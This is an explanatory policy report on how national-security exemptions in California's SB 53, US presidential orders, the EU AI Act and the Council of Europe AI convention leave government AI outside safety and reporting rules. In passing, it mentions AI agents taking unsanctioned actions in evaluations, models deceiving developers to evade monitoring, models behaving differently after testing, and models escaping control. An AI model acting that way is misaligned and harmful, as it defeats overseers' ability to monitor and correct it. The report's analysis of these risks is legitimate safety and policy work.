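# National-security exemptions that leave governments outside their own AI controls

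## What a national-security exemption is and why governments write them

A national-security exemption is any provision or definition that leaves military, defence, intelligence or government-run artificial intelligence outside a rule that binds others. Such exemptions are common. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, compared AI rules in several countries and international bodies in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*. It found that the most wide-ranging frameworks exempt military uses and that defence agencies work mainly under their own standards.

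California provides an example of how an exemption works. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a company that has trained one of the most powerful AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a model escaping control and hurting someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.

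If a federal agency runs the same model on its own servers and sees the same behaviour, the agency does not have to report it to California. The duty falls on the "frontier developer", meaning whoever trained the model or began to train it, and the agency only runs the model. The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" also excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". The developer might still have to report if it learned that its model had injured someone while the agency was using it, because a loss of control that causes injury counts as an incident in its own right. But the law does not require the agency to tell the developer, and a developer can usually see little of what its model does on a classified network.

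### Models, thresholds and loss of control

The law in this example deals with general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into many systems. The term entered regulation with the European Union's AI Act of 2024, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. One such model may power a chatbot, a coding tool and a program that summarises intercepted messages, which makes it dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military or security uses. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be more capable still. Definitions vary, but it roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

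A model's capability is hard to measure and harder to predict, so lawmakers often use a threshold based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. California's threshold is 10^26 operations.

A threshold determines which models a measure covers. The measure may be a duty to report, as in California, or something stronger, such as licensing, a pause or a shutdown power. Licensing requires developers to get official permission before training or releasing a model above the threshold. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 rejected mandatory licensing and set up a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner,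 2026) nonetheless described a de facto licensing system, under a framework that the administration had not published. A pause is a binding halt or slowdown in training or releasing models above a set capability or computing level. A shutdown power lets an authority order a developer to switch a model off, or requires the developer to keep the means of doing so. OpenAI backed a requirement for "effective shutdown controls" in an October 2026 letter to California's governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

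Many of these controls exist because of two technical dangers. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrict or shut down a system, and it is most likely to come from a capable misaligned system. Tests have shown early signs of both. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, published an account of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Schwab and colleagues counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. The testers could see and count these events, so they fall well short of a full loss of control. The events became known because someone was monitoring the agents and published the findings.

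### Four ways out of a rule

An exclusion by purpose depends on what people use a system for, whoever runs it. For example, Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*, places AI for military, defence or national-security purposes outside the Act "regardless of which type of entity is carrying out those activities". The Act therefore exempts a private contractor's targeting software as well as an army's own. Such exclusions are hard to apply to a dual-use model, which has no single purpose, and the Atlantic Council calls their boundaries porous at best. It is concerned that civilian rules may shape the tools armed forces can buy.

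An exclusion by definition defines the regulated party or risk so that government activity falls outside it, and it need not mention the military or intelligence services. California's reporting duty depends on who trained the model. Heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework and sending the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, apply to a "large frontier developer", which must have annual gross revenue above 500 million dollars. An intelligence service has a budget and no revenue in that sense, so it would be hard to classify as a large frontier developer even if it trained a frontier model from scratch. This kind of exclusion is easy to overlook because searching the definitions for the word "military" will not reveal it.

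A waiver leaves a rule in place but lets an official set it aside. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the current name for the US Department of Defense, set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement that does not come from statute. The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible blockers. It sets no time limit on the board's waivers and does not require the department to report them to anyone outside it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets stricter limits on exceptions to President Trump's order that security agencies end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his policy on military AI. An exception can last no more than a year, and the head of the agency must report it to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

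A parallel regime is a separate set of rules, often internal or classified, that applies to exempt activity in place of the general law. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered officials to write a governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, match it to the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate", and add a classified annex. A parallel regime can have strict written rules. The framework that accompanied President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 listed prohibited uses and required risk assessments before deployment, according to the Atlantic Council. It was also easy to remove, because a president could rescind the memorandum by signing a new one. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* records that NSPM-11 did so.

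In practice these forms overlap. A statute excludes AI used for defence purposes, the defence ministry writes its own rules for those uses, and an official in the ministry can waive some of those rules.

### The reasons governments give

Some lawmakers say they exempt national security because they lack the power to regulate it. The EU is the main example. Mishcon de Reya's text of recital 24 of the AI Act bases the military exclusion partly on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which reserves national security to the member states. This is a real legal limit, but it determines only which government should write the rules, so a member state could still bind its own army.

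Secrecy is the reason outsiders accept most easily. A public report on how a military model fails would help an adversary cause those failures. But secrecy alone does not require a full exemption. California's law, for example, lets a company redact parts of its published safety documents to protect national security, provided that it describes and justifies the redactions as far as the security concern permits and keeps the full text for five years. Companies also send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments in confidence. A legislature could apply the same rules to an agency and assign a reviewer with the right clearance.

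Speed has become the most prominent reason in Washington. "Speed wins; speed dominates," said Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, in a January 2026 speech reported by Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. His strategy memorandum calls for the military to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that moving too slowly is a greater danger to the department than "the risks of imperfect alignment", but the memorandum contains no estimate of either risk.

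Fear of rivals drives the hurry to adopt AI for national security. Trump argues in NSPM-11 that competitors are already using AI for military and intelligence work with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties, and that earlier administrations slowed American adoption with "undue bureaucracy". The argument is strong when a rule would substantially reduce capability and rivals would not follow it. It is much weaker against a duty to report failures to a reviewer with security clearance, which takes no capability away from commanders. The case against safety testing falls somewhere in between, because testing takes time but may also keep an unreliable system out of the field.

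Finally, officials maintain that other laws already govern these uses of AI. Recital 24 describes public international law, which includes the law of war, as the "more appropriate" framework for military AI. In NSPM-11, Trump points to the constitutional chain of command and to civil-liberties protections that commanders must uphold. Hegseth, in his January speech, defined responsible AI partly as AI that the department employs "within the laws governing the activities of the department". These laws seriously constrain what people may do with a weapon or a surveillance tool, such as whom they may target and whose messages they may read, but they contain much less about whether a model has learned goals that nobody gave it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that governance models for conventional autonomous weapons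 were rule-based and non-adaptive and did not anticipate modern AI. The administration seems partly to agree, since NSPM-11 orders an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and annual reviews after that.

### When the overseer also runs the models

Advocates of licensing, pauses and shutdown powers assume, seldom saying so, that whoever enforces the measure is also bound by it, or at least does not run the dangerous systems itself. A licensing office can refuse a permit to a company, but it will find it much harder to refuse one to its own government's defence ministry, and it cannot refuse at all if the law does not require the ministry to apply. A pause that stops companies but not a government project gives the project a lead.

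*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a proposal for detecting and responding to AI threats, suggests that developers of some high-risk models might have to prove that national-security risks stay below an acceptable level. It also suggests that a model able to do five to ten years of military research in a single year might call for outright nationalisation, so that only the defence and security community could build and use it. This strictest remedy would give the most dangerous system in the example to the part of government that other laws exempt. That may be the right answer if the fear is theft or a hostile buyer, but it does little to address the fear that the model itself will not stay under control.

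A US official who helps to oversee AI companies also works for one of their very large customers, the Pentagon. In November 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the government would soon set out all the laws that apply to American AI laboratories. He spoke as vice chair of the Super Intelligence Task Force, which President Trump created to establish AI policy, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. About 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3.5 million staff now use AI, up from 80,000 a year earlier, according to his figures in Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026). Much of that use is presumably office work, and a user can be a well-informed regulator. But Michael has an interest in fast access to the models whose makers he helps to oversee. Mondaq's *License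 To Model* describes a wider US policy of seeking unfettered use of AI for the government while restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

None of this makes self-restraint impossible. American nuclear weapons plants and British spy agencies both came under outside review, after long resistance.

### Loss of control and misuse

Critics of exemptions often conflate the worry that an exempt system may go out of control with the worry that officials may use an obedient system to do wrong.

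Most published criticism concerns misuse. In 2023 Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations* criticized the "two-tiered approach" of the Biden administration's AI rules, which largely exempted security agencies, including much of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. It cited secret algorithms that pick out travellers for extra scrutiny, social media monitoring, and facial recognition that misidentifies some groups more than others. It called for an independent oversight body and common baseline standards, with "narrow—and transparent—modifications" where security strictly needs them. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil-liberties group EPIC, made a similar complaint about NSPM-11, which in EPIC's view only pays lip service to constitutional rights.

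Loss of control calls for different safeguards, namely testing, monitoring and a working means of shutdown. Courts, warrants and privacy officers can restrain an official, but they will not notice that a model behaves well under test and differently afterwards. Better control over a system also makes it a more dependable tool for an official who means harm, and a scrupulous agency can lose control of a system without breaking any law. California's exception depends on whether federal activity is "lawful", which is a test of the officials' conduct, so an agency could pass it even if its model had escaped.

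Trump's memorandum requires AI for national security to be "steerable" and "controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. The separate American rules for national-security AI therefore contain a standard close to the one that safety researchers want, but this does not mean that anyone outside the agencies can find out whether a given system meets it.

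### Four questions about any exemption

Exemptions differ too much for a simple count to be useful. They vary in what they exclude, the wording they use to exclude it, what applies instead, and who outside the agency can check.

California's law defines "catastrophic risk" to exclude risks from lawful federal activity, and "frontier developer" to exclude any body that runs a frontier model without having trained one. Federal security agencies are instead subject to NSPM-11 and the department's own directives, and part of this regime is classified.

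The fourth answer is less simple, because some overseers are more independent of an agency than others. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports from companies but has no authority over federal agencies. Under NSPM-11, agency heads report their contract waivers to presidential advisers, and intelligence and defence officials send their testing methods to White House staff for review. These advisers and staff are outside the agency but answer to the same president. Congress can conduct its own inquiries. A private citizen who suspected a breach of the memorandum could not sue under it, because its last clause gives no one the right to enforce it in court.

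## The EU AI Act's exclusion of military, defence and national-security AI

The EU AI Act regulates AI much as the EU regulates other products. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, requires testing and documentation for "high-risk" systems, and sets separate duties for general-purpose AI models. Most duties fall on providers, which develop a system and sell it or use it themselves, and on deployers, which use a system in their work. A public authority can be either, so the Act covers much of what governments do with AI. Article 2(3), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces in full, excludes military, defence and national-security AI in three subparagraphs.

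Under the opening subparagraph, the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law and must not affect the member states' powers over national security, whatever type of entity a state entrusts with the work. Much of this repeats Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. The phrase about entities goes further by covering a company that works for an intelligence service as well as the service itself.

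The Act then excludes AI systems by purpose, "where and in so far" as they are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", with or without modification and "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". Because of the words "in so far", the same system can be exempt in one office and regulated in another. Under recital 24, part of the preamble that guides interpretation of the Act, an agency's use of a product for intelligence is exempt even if a company sold that product for civilian work. "Exclusively" therefore does not confine the exemption to specialist products such as missile guidance, and it restricts sellers much more than users.

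The remaining subparagraph of Article 2(3) covers AI systems outside the EU. A foreign provider must normally comply with the Act if people in the EU use its system's output, since companies could otherwise escape it by processing data abroad. The subparagraph removes this requirement when the output is used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A European intelligence service can therefore buy an analysis from a contractor that runs its AI on another continent, and neither has any duties under the Act.

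Recital 24 also limits the exemption. If anyone uses a military or intelligence system, even temporarily, for another purpose such as humanitarian work or law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. An army that used its drone-vision software to find flood survivors would have to make sure the software complied.

### How national security entered the text

The exemption was much narrower at first. In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to exclude only "AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes". *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a critique by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quotes this line beside the version that replaced it. The proposal did not mention national security. The Commission thought national security was outside the Act by its nature, according to France's remarks in the Council of the EU's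 *Consolidated table of comments* (2021), which collects governments' written views.

Several governments wanted the Act to state the exclusion explicitly. The Netherlands asked for this because national security is an exclusive competence of member states. France proposed a clause making the Act "without prejudice" to Article 4(2), and explained that several institutions feared the EU Court of Justice would interpret the Act differently without it. Slovakia asked for an opinion from the Council's lawyers on whether the EU had the power to regulate, among other things, private companies' supply of AI to national-security bodies. Slovakia wanted to avoid a successful court challenge like those against earlier rules on data flows and data retention.

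Slovenia, which chaired the Council's negotiations in the second half of 2021, added the exclusion for systems "developed or used exclusively for military or national security purposes". The Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021) gives as one reason that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. In October 2022 the Czech presidency's fourth compromise made clear that the exclusion also covered any use of AI systems for military or national security purposes, according to PYMNTS's *EU Council Nears Common Position on AI Act*.

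France pressed hardest for the exclusion. On 18 November 2022, its representative told the other member states' ambassadors that "the exclusion of security and defence … must be maintained at all costs", according to minutes obtained, along with more than 100 other internal documents, for *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025). The ambassadors settled the Council's negotiating position at that meeting, and Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributed the exemptions in it to the will of "a number of Member States". At a later meeting, Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position.

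The European Parliament wanted more prohibitions and fewer exceptions. The last month of negotiations stalled over exceptions for law enforcement and national security and over how to regulate models like the one behind ChatGPT, according to EPIC's *EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after more than 37 hours of talks. *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), the Council's summary of that deal, already includes the protection for "any entity entrusted with tasks" in national security. A parliamentary source told Maggiore and colleagues that the battle over the exemption was "one of the toughest and we lost it".

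Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, traces the phrase about entities to a 2021 draft of the ePrivacy Regulation, which contained it almost word for word. Member states had added it to that draft in response to a defeat in the Court of Justice.

### La Quadrature du Net

Governments lost on 6 October 2020, in a case that La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, and others had brought against rules requiring telecommunications companies to keep customer data for security purposes. The governments argued that EU law did not apply because national security was their responsibility alone. The Court held that the mere fact that a state acts to protect national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable". As Vogiatzoglou explains the ruling, the exception covers only purely governmental activity. Once a state places duties on private firms in a field that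 EU law regulates, EU law applies and the Court can review the state's actions.

The Court also defined national security for the first time, as the primary interest in protecting a state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests. This includes preventing and punishing acts, such as terrorism, that could gravely undermine a country's "constitutional, political, economic or social structures". A threat to national security differs in nature and seriousness from the general risk of disturbances or serious crime, which belongs to public security. A state may order companies to retain everyone's data only if it can show a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable", a condition the Court repeated in the later SpaceNet case. The Court has also held that national security does not cover road safety or the administration of justice.

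Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) conflicts with this case law because its exclusion applies to private companies as well as governments, and that the case law prevails because it interprets the treaties. She says "arguably", and she is right to be cautious. In La Quadrature du Net the Court was interpreting privacy legislation that already covered telecommunications companies. In the AI Act the legislators were deciding what to cover, and nothing obliges the EU to regulate every supplier of software to an intelligence agency. A contractor that willingly sells this software is also in a different position from a telephone company ordered to store data. Prabu and Wisniak (2026), in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, want strict limits on the exemption, but they also leave open whether rulings on electronic communications extend to AI.

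*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* (Constantino and van der Linden, 2025) reaches a narrower and more defensible conclusion, that the treaty did not require the exemption. If so, the member states chose it, at least for private suppliers, and recital 24 overstates the case when it justifies the exclusion by Article 4(2). The Court would probably also use the ruling's definition of national security to decide who may rely on Article 2(3). Under the same ruling, if a state ordered a messaging company to run an AI classifier over its users' traffic, EU data-protection law would still apply to the company even if the AI Act did not.

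### One product, four uses

Suppose a company uses its own general-purpose model to build a system that reads large sets of records and picks out people for closer attention. The company sells the system to a tax office, a police force and an intelligence service in the same member state.

The Act applies to the tax office because it is a civilian deployer. Its bans apply in full, including the ban on social scoring. The heavier duties for high-risk systems may also apply, depending on what the office uses the system to decide.

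The Act also covers police work. The February 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* make clear that preventing and investigating crime, including protecting public security, counts as law enforcement and stays in scope. The Act bans systems that predict from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. Less drastic police systems are probably high-risk, which means the company must manage risks and keep technical documentation, and the police must provide human oversight.

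A company that sells the same AI system to the police and to an intelligence service is selling it for both exempt and non-exempt purposes. Recital 24 keeps such a system inside the Act, so the company must still comply. The Commission gives the example of a firm that offers facial recognition for both law enforcement and national security. But the intelligence service has no duties as a deployer. It can use the system without the oversight that the police must provide and without assessing the effect on fundamental rights. It also does not have to report serious incidents in high-risk systems to the provider and the authorities, as the police do. If the company builds a separate version solely for the service, perhaps one that keeps no activity logs, that version is outside the Act for the company as well.

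If the service lends its version to the police for a burglary investigation, the purpose becomes law enforcement and the Act applies, even if the loan lasts only an afternoon. Recital 24 makes "the entity using the AI system" responsible for compliance, which here means the police, and the Commission adds that they must verify compliance before they start. But the police did not build the system and may lack clearance to see how it works, and the company may never have written the documents the Act requires, because it was not previously required to. In practice the police could comply only by going back to the standard version. Constantino and van der Linden expect that a repurposed military system would usually count as high-risk, and they ask what guarantees that anyone would meet the obligations. The recital contains no such guarantee. The service has no duty to register the system or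 report the loan, so the authority that supervises the police might never learn of it.

The service could also run the police's query itself and give them a name, without lending them the system. Under the purpose test this is still law enforcement and the Act should apply, but an outsider would have trouble proving the purpose.

Terrorism makes the line between national security and policing even harder to draw. The Court cites it as an example of a threat to national security, yet the Act regulates when the police may use live facial recognition to prevent a terrorist attack, so its drafters regarded at least some counter-terrorism as police work. The same officers could use the same system to investigate the same suspect and be either covered by the Act or exempt from it, depending on the purpose they record. ECNL similarly argues that suppliers will not build one tool for a drug investigation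 and another for a bomb threat.

### A model that a state trains for itself

The Act comes closest to addressing loss of control in its duties on general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

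A company that sells such a model in the EU seems to carry these duties even if some of its customers are armies, because Article 2(3) exempts "AI systems" and does not mention models. The neighbouring exemption for scientific research does mention them. It covered "AI systems, including their output" in the Slovenian text of 2021 and covers "AI systems or AI models, including their output" in the final Act. The negotiators updated the research exemption after they added rules on models, but they did not make the same change to Article 2(3). The omission may be deliberate or an oversight. A member state could still argue that applying the model duties to a military supplier interferes with its competence over national security.

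A state that trains its own general-purpose model hardly needs Article 2(3) to avoid the Act's duties on such models. The Act covers providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Putting into service includes building a system for one's own use. For general-purpose models, the Act covers only placing them on the market, which means a first supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge. A defence ministry that trains a model and runs it on its own servers has not supplied it to anyone, so the definition excludes it from the model duties, much as California's revenue test excludes an intelligence service. While the ministry is still developing the model, Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development, apart from tests in real-world conditions.

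Recital 97 of the Act treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service, unless the use is purely internal, is not essential to a service for third parties and does not affect people's rights. A welfare ministry that trained a model and used it to decide claims could therefore face the Act's duties for model providers. The argument is much weaker for a defence ministry, because the recital depends on an AI system being put into service and the Act does not apply to the military system.

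Vogiatzoglou doubts that national-security agencies have the money and skills to develop such systems without industry. If a company trained the model under contract and delivered it to the ministry, this would look like a commercial supply, and the model duties might apply again. The gap is therefore widest for a government with its own researchers and computing centre. This remains hypothetical for most European states, but the gap would exempt the kind of project whose failures would be hardest for outsiders to see.

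### The critics, and how much the exemption matters

ECNL wrote its critique while the Council was still negotiating, and seven other groups signed it, including European Digital Rights and Access Now. It argues that the Act does not regulate national-security policy. The Act sets minimum requirements for products, mostly that they be accurate, robust and secure and work as specified, so leaving out the security sector risks "unreliable and un-secure" AI in the most sensitive settings. Unlike most published criticisms, this argument applies to loss of control as well as misuse. ECNL also argues that nobody can tell in advance which technology will serve only national security. It cites Pegasus, spyware nominally for national security that governments allegedly also used for law enforcement and abused. ECNL proposed a national-security exemption that left other EU law in force, but the negotiators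 did not adopt it.

Besides the treaty, the Council cites two reasons for the exclusion in recital 24, the "specific nature and operational needs" of national-security work and the existence of national rules. Operational need is the more persuasive reason, since an agency cannot publish a description of every system it uses. But France itself proposed a narrower remedy in its 2021 comments, that the Act's transparency duties should not force anyone to publish information that must stay secret in the public interest. This is comparable to California's redaction rule.

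Statewatch, a civil-liberties organisation, argues in *Automating Authority* that the exemption is in tension with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the Court's case law, and expects years of litigation over this and other parts of the Act. The report also describes police lobbying, including an internal document in which an informal group of senior officers claimed to have "triggered important changes in the Council position". The changes it listed concerned biometrics, the classification of systems and exceptions for law enforcement, so they explain how the police won looser rules under the Act more than how the intelligence services were exempted from it.

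Under the Commission's guidelines, police who watch a demonstration to keep order or catch offenders remain bound by the Act, and calling their concern "national security" would not change the purpose. Critics sometimes overstate the exemption, as when Maggiore and colleagues write that police with national-security concerns could now freely target climate demonstrations with AI surveillance. The danger is that a government applies the national-security label anyway and no one can challenge it in time.

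Hungary is the closest there has been to a test of the exemption. In 2025 it criminalised participation in Pride events and, according to Prabu and Wisniak of ECNL, deployed facial recognition against protesters. They think this may directly breach the Act's restrictions on live facial recognition in public places. ECNL, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the campaign group Liberties urged the European Commission to begin infringement proceedings. As of February 2026 Hungary had not invoked the national-security exemption. If it did, the Court's definition would require it to explain how a Pride march could seriously destabilise the country's structures, which would be very difficult. Timing also protected Hungary, because the bans took effect on 2 February 2025 but the rules for enforcing them applied only from 2 August 2026. Member states were still choosing the responsible authorities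 when the Commission reviewed the Act in 2026.

Courts can reject exaggerated national-security claims, as the Spanish Supreme Court did in 2025. The government had cited national security in refusing to release the source code of BOSCO, a system that decides who gets help with electricity bills, and the court ordered access. The ruling sets no precedent on Article 2(3), because the dispute arose before the AI Act took effect and a national court decided it.

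Vogiatzoglou suspects that the exemption may be "more … a power play" than a rule with much practical effect. Agencies depend on industry, and most useful security products also have police or civilian customers, so they fall under the Act. Developing a separate, non-compliant version for intelligence customers may not be profitable. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that he also expects little impact, because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches legal and ethical aspects of AI in Brussels, replied in the same article that this protection usually comes only after rights have been violated.

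Vogiatzoglou's argument is convincing for the companies' duties but much less so for the agencies'. An intelligence service can buy the compliant version and use it without any of a deployer's obligations, whether or not companies build a separate version for intelligence work. A separate version is also cheaper to make than it was for older software. A company may only need to retrain a language model lightly, or remove some of its restrictions, to turn a civilian product into one for intelligence analysts.

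### Guidance, court cases and the 2026 Omnibus

The Commission's February 2025 guidelines, its main statement on Article 2(3), confirm the purpose test and state that the Act applies to Europol and the EU border agency Frontex. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's separate guidance on which systems count as high-risk, which would determine what the police must do with a borrowed system, was still a draft in May 2026.

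The Court had received no case on Article 2(3) when Vogiatzoglou wrote in December 2024. In February 2026, Prabu and Wisniak cited no judgment on it and recommended that campaigners bring a case.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to simplify the Act and postpone parts of it, seems to have left the exemption in Article 2(3) unchanged. According to the Council of the EU, negotiators had five topics left on 6 May 2026, including new bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and the division of work between the AI Office and national authorities, and the exemption was not among them. The Omnibus came into force in July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This delay temporarily narrows the difference between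 the police and the intelligence service in the example, because until then the police must respect the bans but not the high-risk requirements.

### What applies instead

EU data-protection law covers more military, defence and national-security AI than the AI Act does. It also exempts national security, but only within the limits that the Court set in La Quadrature du Net. Vogiatzoglou concludes that EU data-protection law and the Charter apply when an agency's system uses personal data that an internet provider or a police force first collected. Unlike the Council of Europe's newer convention on AI, the European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security. Data-protection law, the Charter and the European Convention, like the other laws that officials point to, protect people from misuse but do not require anyone to test whether a model might evade its operators.

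Some countries' national laws come closer to the AI Act's requirements. The Dutch Intelligence and Security Services Act of 2017 allows the AIVD, the civilian intelligence service, to use algorithmic tools only to protect national security and the democratic legal order. It also requires accurate and complete data and trustworthy models. An independent review committee, the CTIVD, can examine the service's work and has reported on its automated tools for searching public sources. Constantino and van der Linden think the Dutch rules on algorithmic tools may match the AI Act's requirements on human oversight and accuracy, in which case the Netherlands loses little from the exemption. They are more worried about states whose intelligence services have a questionable record, since the AI Act sets no minimum for them.

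France has gone furthest in giving its intelligence services explicit powers. A 2015 law allowed them to run algorithms over large sets of communications metadata to look for terrorists, and a 2024 law allowed the experimental use of an algorithm to detect foreign interference. Prabu and Wisniak call the scope and safeguards of the counter-terrorism programme opaque.

For armed forces, the alternative to the Act is the law of war, chiefly the Hague Regulations of 1907, the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their later protocols. Constantino and van der Linden ask whether a military AI might get out of control. The treaty provision closest to this concern is Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol of 1977, which obliges a state that acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The state carries out this review itself and does not have to publish the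 result. Software that analyses intelligence or plans logistics may not count as a weapon.

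## The Council of Europe convention and national AI laws outside the EU

The Council of Europe's AI treaty leaves out both national security and defence. The EU could justify its own exclusion partly by its limited powers over national security, but the Council of Europe has less justification. It is a separate organisation of 46 states that oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, and its court has ruled on secret surveillance since the 1970s.

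The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention sets broad principles, such as transparency, oversight and accountability, which each country implements through its own laws or policies. It binds governments more tightly than companies. Under Article 3, a country must apply the convention to its public authorities and to contractors acting for them. For other private firms, it can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The exemptions in Article 3 therefore exclude some of the public authorities and contractors that the treaty regulates most strictly.

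### Two exemptions in one article

Under Article 3(2), a country "shall not be required to apply" the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". "Related to" is looser than "exclusively", the word in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act. The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty narrows the exception, which applies "only if and insofar" as the activities concern national security. On that reading, the treaty still covers dual-use systems intended for other purposes, and ordinary police work as long as national security interests "are not at stake". But the report is not an authoritative interpretation, and a government could easily claim that such interests are at stake in a terrorism case.

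The convention exempts national-security activities on the "understanding" that they comply with applicable international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions. The explanatory report adds that any security measure that interferes with human rights must have a basis in law and, where the relevant treaty requires it, be necessary and proportionate. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) still calls the provision a "blanket exemption", which is a fair description of its effect on the convention's own duties. The condition mostly restates obligations that countries already have, and these differ between countries. The United States and Japan signed the AI convention but cannot be parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, so fewer obligations are "applicable" to them.

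Article 3(4) excludes defence unconditionally: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. They noted in the explanatory report that international law still covers military AI, but did not write this into the article. A signals-intelligence agency that belongs to a defence ministry might prefer to call its work defence, because the treaty would then impose no conditions on it.

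Article 3(3) of the convention exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This matters for loss of control because a capable model may first misbehave during testing. Developers who expect a test to stay inside an isolated network could reasonably think the exemption covers them, and discover their mistake only when the model escapes.

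### What the European Convention on Human Rights does differently

The older European Convention on Human Rights has no national-security exclusion. *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), a position paper from CINGO, the body that represents international NGOs at the Council of Europe, points out that the older treaty binds every member of the Council because a state must ratify it to join. Governments may limit some rights, including privacy, for national security, but they must show that the limit has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society. In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may need secret surveillance, but it required adequate and effective guarantees against abuse. In a war or an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, a government can suspend some rights, though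 never the ban on torture, and it must notify the Council of Europe.

A government that relies on national security under the European Convention therefore has to justify what it did, and a court may disagree. Under the AI convention, it only has to show that the activity falls within the exemption. The AI convention also calls for independent oversight of compliance, but countries need not extend this to their security services.

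The European Court is also a limited check on AI, because victims must usually exhaust the national courts first and secrecy may prevent them from learning that an AI system was involved. The Court's ruling closest to loss of control is *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), about a methane explosion at a rubbish tip that killed 39 people. It held that the right to life obliges states to regulate and supervise dangerous activities, public or private. A lawyer could argue that a government running a dangerous AI model has the same duty. That would extend the ruling a long way, from a known hazard at a rubbish tip to a disputed one in a classified laboratory, but the European Convention does not rule out the argument.

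### One ratification

The AI convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three from members of the Council of Europe. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026.

The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three required from Council members. None of the EU's member states has signed separately. Unless more countries sign, the three will have to come from the fifteen other European signatories, which include the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The EU also declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so the treaty will place no new duties on a contractor whose software falls outside the Act because it serves only an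 intelligence agency.

### Purpose, agency or public release

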